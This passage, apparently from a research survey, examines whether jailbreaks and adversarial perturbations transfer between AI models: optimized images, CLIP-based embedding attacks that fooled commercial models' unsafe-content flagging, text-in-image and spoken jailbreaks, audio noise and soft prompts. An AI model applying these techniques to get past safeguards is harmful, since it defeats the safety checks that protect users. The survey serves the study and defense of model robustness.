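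The third comparison kept the architecture, the projector's starting values and the data fixed and varied only the length of training. The researchers optimized an image on a model after one pass through its training data, then tried it on later checkpoints of the same model, after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 passes. The effect was strongest at 1.25 and 1.5 passes, weaker at 2 and close to the baseline at 3. Further training on the same data is therefore enough to remove nearly all of the attack's effect.

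Two models can be about equally good at describing pictures and answering questions yet respond quite differently to the same optimized image. Benchmark scores stopped improving after about two passes, according to Karamcheti and colleagues, but the image kept losing its effect between the second pass and the third. The one-stage and two-stage models were also close in ability, but no images transferred between them.

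### Strong transfer from close relatives

In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues pooled the nine models from these comparisons: the basic one-stage model, its two-stage version, four checkpoints trained for longer and three models with additional data. They chose one model as the target, optimized an image on one, two or all eight of the others, and repeated this with different targets. Transfer improved with more source models. With eight, it came close to the highest possible score on every target except the two-stage model, to which the images still did not transfer.

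The number of source models cannot explain this success, since images optimized against more varied groups of eight models had not transferred. The source models apparently also have to resemble the target. However, the two experiments differ in more than the choice of models, because the reported scores for the varied groups come from AdvBench and those for the close relatives come from the large generated dataset.

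Some of these targets were also easy because their sources included both earlier and later checkpoints. For example, an image that works on the checkpoints at 1.25 and 2 passes will probably also work on the one at 1.5. But transfer was also strong to the checkpoint at 3 passes, which had no later checkpoint among its sources.

The two-stage model was one of the eight source models whenever another model was the target. Every attacked model in the study was jailbroken, so some images must jailbreak the two-stage model together with seven related models. The search found such images only when it could use the two-stage model's gradients.

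An attacker will rarely have eight models closely related to a closed commercial model. The result may matter more for a company that lightly fine-tunes an open vision-language model and keeps the new weights private, because an attacker could train several variants of the same open model and use them to develop the jailbreak. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test this case, and whether it works would depend on how much the company's training had changed the model.

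### A conflicting report

Niu and colleagues claimed in 2024 that images optimized on three versions of MiniGPT-4 jailbroke four other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues are unsure why their own results differ, but they point to weaknesses in the evidence. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that did not begin with a listed refusal phrase as a success, so nonsense could count. They also did not report how often the same requests succeeded without an attack. Their success rate on LLaVA, about 25%, was roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues saw on similar models with unoptimized images.

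One published example was supposed to show an image making LLaVA write a fake news story about a politician. Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the same request with no image and got a nearly identical story. These objections do not prove that the images had no effect on other models.

### Limits of the negative result

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that image jailbreaks can transfer. They made all their images with one family of methods, gradient descent on the likelihood of prepared answers, and lacked the computing power to try more elaborate ones. A different search might find images that transfer, and Cui and colleagues have since reported some. They attribute the earlier failures to overfitting to the source model.

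The study also looked only for universal images, meaning images that work with hundreds or thousands of requests. An image optimized for a single request might transfer better or worse. The targets were open models, mostly small, that pass image features through a projector, so the findings may not carry over to much larger commercial models or to models that first convert an image into discrete tokens.

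The researchers acknowledge that they don't define "highly similar". They chose the nine models by training history, and by most descriptions the two-stage model belongs among them. It has the same components and instruction data as the basic model and nearly the same ability, yet it was the only target that no attack developed on a group of related models worked on. If researchers call two models similar only after an attack has transferred between them, similarity doesn't explain the transfer. To predict transfer, they would need a measure of similarity that they can compute before trying the attack and that places the two-stage model far from the other eight.

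## Image perturbations that do transfer

Many optimized images transfer to other models, even though image jailbreaks may not. Adversarial noise has transferred between image classifiers since researchers first tested for it. More recently, noise optimized on freely available image encoders has made commercial vision-language models describe pictures incorrectly.

### Transfer between image classifiers

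Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that made a network misclassify a handwritten digit, then tested the altered digits on other networks. Digits that fooled a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while stronger random noise caused no errors in the smaller network. Digits altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Altered digits also fooled networks trained on a separate set of digits, so the weakness did not come from one set of training examples.

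Transfer became much more common once attackers allowed larger changes. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked 100 photographs that five large classifiers all labeled correctly. Untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, transferred from one classifier to another 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, always worked on the classifier they were optimized on but at most 4% of the time on the others, and stronger noise did not help. When the researchers optimized the noise on four classifiers together, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the photographs.

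They also tried the images on Clarifai, a commercial service with unknown training data and its own set of labels. With noise from the four classifiers, Clarifai returned labels close to the chosen one for 18% of the images, compared with 2% with noise from a single classifier.

Geometry explains why noise meant to cause any wrong label transfers more easily than noise meant to cause a particular one. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different classifiers were almost perpendicular, so the direction that most quickly misleads one classifier is a poor guide to the best direction for another. But when they mapped how the classifiers labeled altered versions of one photograph, the regions labeled correctly had closely matching borders. Noise that pushes an image out of that region on one classifier will therefore often do so on the others. Farther from the original photograph, the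 classifiers gave different wrong labels, which makes it much harder to get a particular label to transfer.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred attacks, including both kinds, under common conditions on 1,000 images. Each attack could change any color value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives success rates for four attacks optimized on the convolutional network ResNet-50. VGG-16 is also a convolutional network, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which have a quite different architecture.

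| Attack | Goal | ResNet-50 (source), % | VGG-16, % | ViT, % | Swin, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Any wrong label | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| OPS | Any wrong label | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 |
| Logit | Chosen label | 57.2 | 22.8 | 2.4 | 10.5 |
| L2T | Chosen label | 100.0 | 80.5 | 41.5 | 84.3 |

I-FGSM follows the source model's gradient in small steps. OPS, the best untargeted attack, and L2T, the best targeted one, apply random or learned transformations to the image during the search, so the noise has to work on many versions of it. OPS succeeds 96.5% of the time and L2T 77.6%, averaged over the seven ordinary classifiers other than the source. Targeted attacks are still weaker, but they no longer need several source models.

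Using several source models is not enough by itself either. At this pixel limit, the method that averages over four convolutional networks produced the chosen label less than 1% of the time on each of four vision transformers. Defenses also stop many targeted attacks. L2T succeeded 0.2% of the time on a classifier trained to resist adversarial noise. OPS, used as a targeted attack, succeeded 45.2% of the time on the same classifier but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16.

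In the two untargeted rows, which use the same source and pixel limit, a better search raised success on ViT from 7.5% to 90.6%. A failure to transfer is therefore evidence that a particular search method didn't find a transferable image, and only weaker evidence that none exists.

### Making a model describe a different picture

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a vision-language model can say anything about a picture. Attackers can still control its description without using a vision-language model to make the perturbation. They use CLIP, an image encoder trained together with a text encoder on captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. Many groups have published encoders of this type, and many open vision-language models contain one.

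Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a dog and wants other models to describe a street market. The attacker picks a photograph of a market as the goal image and searches for a small change to the dog photograph that maximizes

similarity = average over encoders *f* of cos(*f*(dog + change), *f*(market)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A caption can take the place of the goal image, because CLIP puts both in the same space. A pixel limit keeps the altered photograph looking like a dog to a person. Neither a language model nor a desired answer appears in the formula. The attack works if the target's own encoder also computes market-like features, because the target will then describe a market as it normally would.

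Early versions of this attack did poorly on commercial models. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the noise in the failed attacks was spread almost evenly over the image, with little recognizable structure. Some models described the altered picture as blurry or abstract. Their method, M-Attack, compares a different random crop of the altered image with the goal image at each step, and averages over three CLIP encoders. The crops overlap, mostly near the center, so the noise has to build up details of the goal image that still work when part of the picture is missing.

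Comparing whole images instead of crops gave the highest similarity between the altered image and the goal image on the source encoders, but the lowest success on commercial models. Using only one encoder also cut success by about 40%. In a test on 100 images, the full method succeeded on 95% with GPT-4o, 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5. Whole-image matching with a single CLIP encoder succeeded on at most 2% with any of these models.

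*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) optimized a single noise pattern that an attacker can add to any picture, instead of making new noise for each one. The pattern moves the picture's vector away from its original position without targeting a particular description. The search uses a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders and, at each step, favors those that the pattern does not yet fool.

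Huang and colleagues measured success as the share of a model's normal performance that the noise destroyed. If a model names 80% of pictures correctly and the noise lowers this to 40%, the success rate is 50%. On nine CLIP-type encoders outside the pool, the attack's average success rate in picture classification rose from 48.4% with one source encoder to 69.2% with 16 and 75.6% with 64. The strongest pattern also lowered the caption scores of four vision-language models on a standard set of photographs, by between 28.6% for MiniGPT-4 and 64.1% for BLIP-2. These figures measure damage to captions, so they are not comparable with the rates at which M-Attack produced a chosen description.

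### O-Attack and the 2026 models

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success so far on recent commercial models. Its method, O-Attack, starts from the same three CLIP encoders as M-Attack but compares the images at several of the encoders' late layers instead of only at the output. It also randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the search and penalizes noise that works much better on some encoders or crops than on others. The table shows success rates under the same pixel limit as the classifier benchmark.

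| Target | M-Attack, % | FOA-Attack, % | M-Attack-V2, % | MPCAttack, % | O-Attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 46.5 | 43.5 | 77.2 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
| Average of ten models | 36.2 | 44.0 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 77.1 |

FOA-Attack also uses the same three encoders, so the gain over the two older methods comes from a better search. The lead over the stronger of the two newer rivals is about 31 points on GPT-5.4 but only a few points on Claude and Gemini. The Gemini result may be for a small model, since the paper cites the Flash-Lite documentation for Gemini 3.1.

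To judge an attempt, the researchers had the target model caption both the altered image and the goal image. A language model then rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. Li and colleagues had used a similar procedure but with a threshold of only 0.3. This lower threshold is one reason M-Attack's 95% success rate on GPT-4o can't be compared directly with its 29.1% on GPT-5.4.

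A description can count as a success without capturing the whole goal image. Li and colleagues also listed keywords for each goal image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many the description contained. On GPT-4o, the description matched at least half of the keywords for 54% of the images and all of them for 13%. But chance resemblance between captions can account for very little of O-Attack's 77.1%, because an older method called COA averaged only 0.6% on the ten models under the stricter threshold.

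O-Attack affects answers to questions as well as captions. When Nie and colleagues asked six of the models ordinary questions about pictures, the attack lowered their average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. More reasoning did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort, perhaps because the model reasons about features that are already wrong.

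Causing a model to misidentify what an image shows can also defeat a safety measure without overriding a refusal. When Nie and colleagues asked models to decide whether pictures contained unsafe content, GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models were still following their instructions to flag unsafe content, but they misidentified a violent scene as, say, a decorated kitchen.

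Halving the pixel limit reduced average transfer success on six commercial models from 81.4% to 47.7%, while keeping the original limit but using only one CLIP encoder reduced it to 60.0%. Even so, noise from that one openly available encoder misled most of these models more than half the time.

### Pictures of legible text

In FigStep, the attacker writes the harmful request into an image as an unfinished list and asks the model, in the accompanying message, to complete it. Cui and colleagues describe attacks of this kind as independent of the model, though each new request needs a new image. FigStep therefore works across models but is not universal, by the definitions used for optimized attacks.

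Text in an image transfers because developers train vision-language models to read. Two models may represent a word in quite different coordinates, but both have learned to connect its shape with its meaning. A model that reads a request may still refuse it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, FigStep worked on all the open models but almost never on GPT-4V, which may have read the words and refused, as it would a typed request.

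The noise in the best embedding attacks may work in partly the same way. When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's noise for a few pictures, it showed outlines of objects from the goal image, while noise from weaker attacks was more fragmented. The altered photograph may therefore contain a faint picture of the market that people overlook but most vision models could detect.

### Why the goal of the attack matters

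Li and colleagues think the perturbations transfer because nearly all vision models learn to identify the main objects in a picture, whatever their training data. This may also explain why false descriptions could transfer when jailbreaks do not.

An embedding attack only needs to make the encoder output the wrong features. Each developer has already trained the projector and language model to turn market-like features into words about a market, so the attacker can rely on that training in every target, even though the projectors differ. The attacker has no such training to rely on with a jailbreak image, because developers do not train models to stop refusing in response to an image. The search has to find features that happen to have this effect in the source model's projector and language model, and another model may respond to those features differently.

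### Are the targets related to CLIP?

The transfer could have a narrower cause, a similarity between CLIP and the encoders in commercial models. Companies rarely disclose these encoders, but they may be derived from CLIP or trained on similar images and captions. If that similarity explains the transfer, noise made using CLIP might not affect a model with an unrelated encoder.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Huang and colleagues tested their pattern on nine encoders, all variants of CLIP, and the vision-language models they attacked also use CLIP-type encoders. Nie and colleagues attacked 24 models, and LLaVA 1.6, whose predecessors were built on CLIP, was the most vulnerable, at 95.5%.

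Nie and colleagues also compared two of their CLIP encoders with the encoders of LLaVA 1.6 and InternVL 3.5. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks arrange the same images in a similar pattern, even if their coordinates differ. The late layers were similar, and one pair matched more closely slightly before the final layer than at it. But the attack worked at least 90% of the time on both LLaVA and InternVL, so we can't tell from this comparison whether success declines as the encoders become less alike. Outsiders can't make the same measurement on closed models.

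The commercial models probably do not contain any of the source encoders unchanged. Whole-image matching on a single CLIP encoder brings the altered image very close to the goal image on that encoder, so it should have worked well on a model that used the same one. But it succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. The commercial models' encoders may still be more distantly related to the source encoders, though this would not guarantee transfer. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, noise made with one CLIP encoder reduced the performance of other CLIP-type encoders by only about half.

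Transfer between classifiers does not require a common encoder. Noise optimized on ResNet-50 works on vision transformers that share none of its weights and little of its architecture. But those classifiers learned the same task from much the same photographs, so similar training could still be the cause. O-Attack worked on models from many companies, which suggests that transfer is not limited to closely related models. Even on Seed 2.0, the most resistant of the 24 models tested, it succeeded 49.2% of the time.

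The models' relationship to CLIP could still explain much of the success of images that induce false descriptions. It cannot explain why jailbreak images fail to transfer, because the ones that Schaeffer and colleagues optimized usually failed even between models with the same frozen encoder.

The search methods also differed, so the goal may not fully explain the difference in transfer. M-Attack and O-Attack use random crops, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues followed the gradient on the whole image. Cui and colleagues report a transferable jailbreak image, which they found with a search that randomly rotates, scales and moves the image and rewards answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. A cleaner test would use the same source models and transformations to optimize one set of images for false descriptions and another for jailbreaks, then try both sets on the same target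 models. None of these studies ran that comparison.

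## Attacks through audio

An attacker can adjust a recording about as finely as an image, because one second of speech holds roughly 16,000 amplitude values. A recording can also carry spoken words, so researchers can use audio to compare optimized noise with ordinary language sent through the same continuous channel. Images allow this comparison only in part.

### Speech recognizers

Researchers first attacked systems that only turn speech into text. The attacker alters a recording of one sentence so that the recognizer writes down another. Carlini and Wagner did this to the open recognizer DeepSpeech in 2018, but they left open whether such recordings would fool other recognizers. A later survey, *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), found almost no transfer of optimized recordings, even between models trained on the same data with the same architecture, settings and random seed. (Two training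 runs with the same seed can still produce different weights, because parallel hardware doesn't always do its arithmetic in the same order.)

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the cause. They could not use DeepSpeech because its transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever part they changed, so they built a far smaller recognizer for the spoken digits one to nine, with about 250,000 parameters. It cuts a recording into short overlapping frames and summarizes each with a fixed formula called MFCC. A recurrent network then reads the frames in order, carrying information forward, and assigns a letter to each. A final step merges the letters into a word.

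The researchers trained five copies with identical settings. They optimized recordings until one copy recognized a chosen wrong digit with more than 99% confidence, and counted a transfer if another copy recognized the same digit. They then changed one part of the design at a time, retrained five copies and repeated the attack.

| Version of the recognizer | Transfer rate, % |
|---|---|
| Original | 42 |
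| Images of handwritten digits in place of recordings | 19 |
| Trainable layers in place of MFCC | 60 |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent network | 88 |
| One label for the whole recording | 99 |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19 |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4 |

Nearly every attack transferred when the recognizer gave a single label, as an image classifier does, so sound itself is evidently not the obstacle. Much of the difficulty comes from how much of the output has to be right. If each digit had a 42% chance of transferring independently of the others, all four would transfer about 3% of the time, close to the 4% measured. A typical English sentence has around 15 words, drawn from a vocabulary of many thousands. The images that Bailey and colleagues optimized also had to produce one exact sentence.

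A jailbreak doesn't require exact wording, so the low rates for speech recognition don't show that audio jailbreaks must fail on other models.

Another survey, *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), disputes the earlier conclusion. It suggests that the failed recordings were overfitted to DeepSpeech, and that transfer may depend more on how robust the altered features are than on how similar the models are. Its main example is CommanderSong, an attack that hides spoken commands in music. With random noise added during the search, CommanderSong's recordings transferred from the open recognizer Kaldi to the commercial service iFlytek.

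In 2024, Fang and colleagues reported fooling several commercial speech services with a zero-query attack, one that never contacts its target during the search. The attack optimizes each recording on a varied set of recognizers, starting from a quiet copy of the spoken command. Recognizers pretrained on unlabeled speech are also unusually vulnerable to transferred attacks, according to *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*. However, *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a lack of transfer as the usual result and attributes it to optimizing on a single model. As with image classifiers, a better search can apparently find transferable attacks that a simpler one misses.

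Attacks based on signal processing transfer without any gradient search. They distort a spoken command but keep the features a recognizer extracts close to those of the original, so a person hears noise while the recognizer transcribes the command. Abdullah and colleagues recommend further study of these attacks because they work across recognizers.

### Optimized recordings on audio-language models

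Some voice assistants transcribe a recording and pass the text to an ordinary language model. End-to-end models skip the transcript and process representations of the sound itself. Most use continuous vectors, while a few convert the sound into tokens.

In *AudioJailbreak*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) optimized recordings on eight end-to-end models that use continuous vectors. Each recording contained a harmful request in a synthetic voice, plus a perturbation that made the model more likely to begin its response by complying. They then tried each recording on the other models and on SpeechGPT and ICHIGO, which read discrete audio tokens.

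They sampled ten answers to each recording and excluded requests that a target already answered without an attack. The number of requests left for each target, out of 50, can be inferred from the published percentages. For example, every per-try rate for SALMONN is a multiple of 1/30, which fits three requests with ten tries each. The table gives these inferred counts and summarizes the results across all the source models.

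| Target | Requests left, of 50 | Success per try, average over sources, % | At least one success in ten tries, lowest and highest source, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 50 | 0.5 | 0–4 |
| Mini-Omni2 | about 46 | 8 | 4–48 |
| SpeechGPT (tokens) | about 44 | 2 | 9–21 |
| Mini-Omni | 40 | 15 | 35–58 |
| LLaSM | 39 | 2 | 3–15 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 28 | 20 | 11–29 |
| ICHIGO (tokens) | 27 | 24 | 15–37 |
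| BLSP | 13 | 37 | 23–54 |
| Qwen-Audio | 8 | 12 | 13–63 |
| SALMONN | 3 | 19 | 33–100 |

The result is clearest for Qwen2-Audio because, without an attack, it answered none of the 50 requests. Recordings optimized on Qwen2-Audio succeeded in 83.6% of tries, but those optimized on the other seven models succeeded in an average of 0.5%. Chen, Song and colleagues suspect that Qwen2-Audio differs from the other models because of its private training data.

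The higher rates mostly come from models that were already easy to jailbreak. SALMONN had answered about 47 of the 50 requests without an attack, so its 100% success rate means that the remaining three each succeeded at least once in ten tries. BLSP has the highest average success rate per try, but only 13 requests were left to attack. A model that complies with most harmful requests may be so close to answering the rest that almost any disturbance changes its answer. Comparing the attacks with random noise of the same strength would test this, but the transfer results include no such comparison.

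The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. On Mini-Omni, the average success rate is 15% per try, but it rises to 48% when one success in ten tries is enough. Excluding requests that succeeded without an attack does not entirely remove this effect, because a model that answers with some randomness can refuse a request in one set of tries and comply in the next.

Still, the results show some pattern. Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2, which are closely related, were each other's best source of attacks, with 20% to 23% success per try. But similar names don't reliably predict transfer, since recordings optimized on Qwen-Audio never worked on Qwen2-Audio.

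Results for the two models that read tokens fall within the range of results for the others. The attacker had no gradients from either model, so any success on them had to come from transfer. This suggests that converting sound into tokens neither blocks transfer nor makes it reliable, but two models are too few to settle the matter. The same question arises for models that convert images into tokens.

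GPT-4o-Audio, OpenAI's commercial model, resisted every harmful request in the test, whichever source model the recordings came from. A second version of the attack adds a recording after a user's innocent question and succeeds if the model replies with a fixed, rude refusal. Depending on the source model, 13% to 34% of these attacks succeeded at least once in ten tries.

This version resembles prompt injection more than a jailbreak, because the model's safety training was not mainly meant to prevent replies like this one. The added recording also includes the instruction as speech. Chen, Song and colleagues report that some of their spoken carriers succeeded on a model without any perturbation, so much of the success on GPT-4o-Audio may come from the spoken instruction.

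### Four models with the same type of encoder

Wang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *GRM*, tested transfer between four audio-language models that all use the encoder Whisper-Large-v3. For each model, they optimized a single noise pattern to work with many requests and added it to the spectrogram. The patterns succeeded on 82% to 92% of test requests on their source models, but in most cases a pattern succeeded less often on another model.

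This resembles the result for jailbreak images, which usually failed to transfer even between models with the same frozen encoder. The audio comparison is less exact because developers may have trained their copies of Whisper further. Still, it suggests that starting from the same encoder is not enough for an attack to transfer.

Noise optimized on Qwen2.5-Omni was a partial exception. The table compares it with other inputs on two of the targets. The last two rows show text jailbreaks that Wang, Na and colleagues optimized on the text-only model Llama 2 7B and converted to speech. AutoDAN, unlike GCG, produces readable prompts.

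| Input | LLaMA-Omni2, % | MERaLiON, % |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken request without an attack | 26.0 | 6.7 |
| Noise optimized on the target itself | 81.7 | 92.3 |
| Noise optimized on Qwen2.5-Omni | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| GCG suffix read aloud | 27.9 | 24.0 |
| AutoDAN prompt read aloud | 52.9 | 88.5 |

Noise optimized on Qwen2.5-Omni kept about three-quarters or more of the gain over the baseline that target-specific noise achieved. So optimized sound can transfer well between some pairs of models.

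This noise covered all 128 frequency bands of the spectrogram, because narrower noise had worked poorly on Qwen2.5-Omni. The noise for the other three models covered only 48 bands. The broader noise also did more damage to ordinary speech, raising LLaMA-Omni2's word error rate on normal recordings from 11% to 43% and MERaLiON's from 5% to 29%. Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Omni is harder to jailbreak and so yields stronger attacks, as Ball and colleagues' results suggested for text suffixes from Llama 3.2. These explanations are hard to separate because only one source model was exceptional.

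The written prompt that accompanied the audio in the attacks told the model to answer in detailed steps and to begin with a compliant phrase. This could make transfer look stronger than it was, because every target could read the prompt, so the noise did not have to produce the compliant opening on its own.

The other is the judge, Llama Guard 3. When Chen, Song and colleagues tested the same judge on answers to their basic recordings, it flagged about three-quarters of the answers that their own classifier counted as failed jailbreaks, including some that only repeated the request. Wang, Na and colleagues checked their judge against three people on 20 answers from Qwen2-Audio under attack. The judge counted 18 successes, and the people counted 17.3 on average. But this check covered only one model, on which the attack usually succeeded, and a judge's false alarms matter most where an attack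 often fails.

### Text jailbreaks read aloud

In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied omni-models, which are single models trained to handle text, sound and often images. They used three methods to write text jailbreaks, then converted the text to speech with a commercial voice generator. PAP rewrites a request as a persuasive appeal, AutoDAN-Turbo develops its own strategies automatically, and ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task.

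The transfer test used four other models and only the prompts that scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni. Scores come from the StrongREJECT judge and run from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores, so 0.71 does not mean that 71% of attempts succeeded.

| Spoken input | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | InteractiveOmni | GPT-4o-Audio | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
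| PAP | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The plain requests cover all 100 harmful behaviors in the benchmark, whereas the transferred prompts had already worked on Qwen3-Omni and may involve easier requests. This could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it. Two of the targets are from the same family as the source model. GPT-4o-Audio is not, yet PAP worked equally well on it. The recordings that Chen, Song and colleagues optimized to obtain harmful answers had failed completely on a version of the same commercial model.

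Reading a jailbreak aloud does not always preserve it. InteractiveOmni gave much less harmful answers to the spoken versions than to the written ones, with PAP falling from 0.82 to 0.40. ReNeLLM lost strength on most models, probably because its prompts depend on formatting that speech distorts. To account for the differences, Chen, Yu and colleagues compared the internal vectors that a model computes for the spoken and written versions of a prompt. If *δ* is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of vectors, a measure of how different they are, then

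|P(harmful answer to speech) − P(harmful answer to text)| ≤ √(*δ*/2).

A divergence of 0.02 would allow a difference of at most 10 percentage points. At 2 or more, the formula sets no limit on the difference.

On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimated divergence was 0.02 for PAP and 0.22 for AutoDAN-Turbo, but 3.33 for ReNeLLM. On InteractiveOmni, it was above 3 for all three. Spoken jailbreaks lost the most effectiveness where the model represented speech and text differently. The estimates are approximate and depend on a trained classifier. The formula compares two inputs to a single model, so it explains how a jailbreak can pass from text to speech, but not why it also works on other models.

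An earlier test by Chen, Song and colleagues was less favorable to spoken jailbreaks. They read five kinds of text jailbreak aloud to four models, with ten tries per request. On FunAudioLLM, which transcribes speech before answering, the four readable kinds succeeded on 82% to 98% of requests, compared with 24% for plain spoken requests. The fifth kind, GCG suffixes, lowered the rate to 15% when spoken, although it had raised the rate from 10% to 49% when typed. GCG suffixes depend on punctuation and made-up words that speech recognition does not recover.

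On the three end-to-end models in that test, the readable jailbreaks mostly did worse than plain requests. One exception was DeepInception, which sets the request in nested fictional scenes and raised success on Qwen2-Audio from 4% to 58%. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to length, because some encoders accept only 30 seconds of audio and token-based models need many tokens for a long recording. The model may therefore never process most of a long jailbreak.

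### Speech and noise in the same channel

A spoken jailbreak and optimized noise both reach an end-to-end model as amplitude values, and the same encoder processes both. Yet spoken PAP prompts work on several models from different companies, while optimized noise usually loses most of its effect on other models. A continuous input is therefore not enough to prevent transfer, and the difference must come from what the signal contains or how the attacker found it.

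Spoken words transfer between models more readily than adversarial noise, most likely because developers train every speech model to connect the sounds of words with their meaning. That training doesn't require two models to respond alike to a noise pattern that an attacker found on one of them. The same reason seems to explain why legible words in images transfer.

However, spoken jailbreaks differ from noise in two ways. They consist of words, and they follow a strategy that a person could understand. GCG suffixes read aloud help separate the effects of these differences because they contain words and syllables but have little overall meaning. In the tests by Wang, Na and colleagues, these suffixes raised the average success rate on the four models from 17.8% to 36.3%, while AutoDAN's readable prompts raised it to 75.7%. Pronounceable text seems to help less than a message that makes sense.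 The comparison is imperfect because speech destroys parts of a GCG suffix, and because the two methods may differ in strength even when typed.

The partial successes in *AudioJailbreak* neither contradict nor confirm this explanation. Every recording in its transfer test began as a clearly spoken harmful request, and people could usually still recognize the request after optimization. The target model could therefore get the request from the speech, and the added noise only had to make it less likely to refuse. Models like SALMONN and BLSP rarely refused anyway. On Qwen2-Audio, which refused consistently, the recordings almost always failed even though they still contained the spoken request.

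The noise from Qwen2.5-Omni is harder to explain by shared speech understanding. It is the same for every request, so it carries no information about any particular one, yet it kept most of its effect on two other models. Perhaps it damages something these models need to refuse, while leaving enough of the speech for them to follow the request. The written instruction also helped. So shared speech understanding explains why spoken jailbreaks transfer, but some optimized sounds must transfer for another reason.

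The line between noise and speech may not be sharp. The 2025 paper *"I am bad"* examined optimized audio jailbreaks and found that they encoded first-person toxic statements that people could not hear. Such audio might transfer if other models recognized the same hidden words, or fail to transfer if only the source model did. One could test this by optimizing recordings that start from music instead of a spoken request, transcribing them with several unrelated speech recognizers, and checking whether the ones with recognizable words transfer more often. *AudioJailbreak* includes recordings based on music and everyday sounds, but its transfer table covers only those that start from a spoken request.

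## Soft prompts and other attacks on a model's own vectors

An optimized image or sound passes through an encoder and usually a projector before it reaches the language model, and it may contain faint shapes or speech that other models recognize. With a soft prompt, the attacker sets the language model's input vectors directly, so soft prompts are the cleanest test of whether continuous attacks transfer.

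### How attackers train a soft prompt

Soft prompts began as a cheap way to adapt a model to an ordinary task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. The developer leaves the model's weights alone, puts a few extra vectors before the input and trains only those. An attacker does the same with harmful requests and compliant answers. If *P* is a list of *k* vectors with *d* numbers each, the search minimizes

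loss(*P*) = −average log *p*(compliant answer | *P*, embeddings of the request),

where the average runs over many requests. This is the loss for jailbreak images with vectors in place of pixels. The gradient applies directly to all *k* × *d* numbers. With 80 vectors of length 4,096, the search can adjust 327,680 of them.

This freedom makes soft prompts powerful on the source model. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, found that attacks on embeddings overcame safety training more efficiently than text attacks or fine-tuning. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compared soft and text suffixes on a harmless goal, getting a model to answer in German. Across 30 prompts, soft suffixes succeeded 97% of the time on one small model and 93% on another, and text suffixes with the same internal target did worse.

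An attacker can also alter the embeddings of the request itself instead of adding new ones, as in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026). The visible text stays the same. For all these attacks, the attacker has to run the model themselves, so they mainly threaten open models.

### Eight independently trained models

Gupta and colleagues tested soft prompts on eight language models, in three groups with equal embedding length:

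| Embedding length | Models |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B |
| 4,096 | Llama 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct, Qwen3 8B |
| 5,120 | Llama 2 13B, Qwen3 14B, Mistral Nemo |

They trained 80 vectors on each model, repeated this with five random seeds, and inserted the results unchanged into the other models of the group. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, they measured the loss on prepared answers and had a judge rate the model's actual answers, using requests that were not in the training set. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and they subtracted the rating it gave to answers produced without the attack from its rating with the attack. The two measures could disagree, because some successful soft prompts produced harmful answers worded quite differently from the prepared ones.

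Hardly any of the soft prompts made another model's answers more harmful. Their strength on the source model also varied widely with the random seed. The researchers say this instability limits their conclusions about language models, and a soft prompt that barely works on its source model is a poor test of transfer. But even those that worked well on their source model failed on others.

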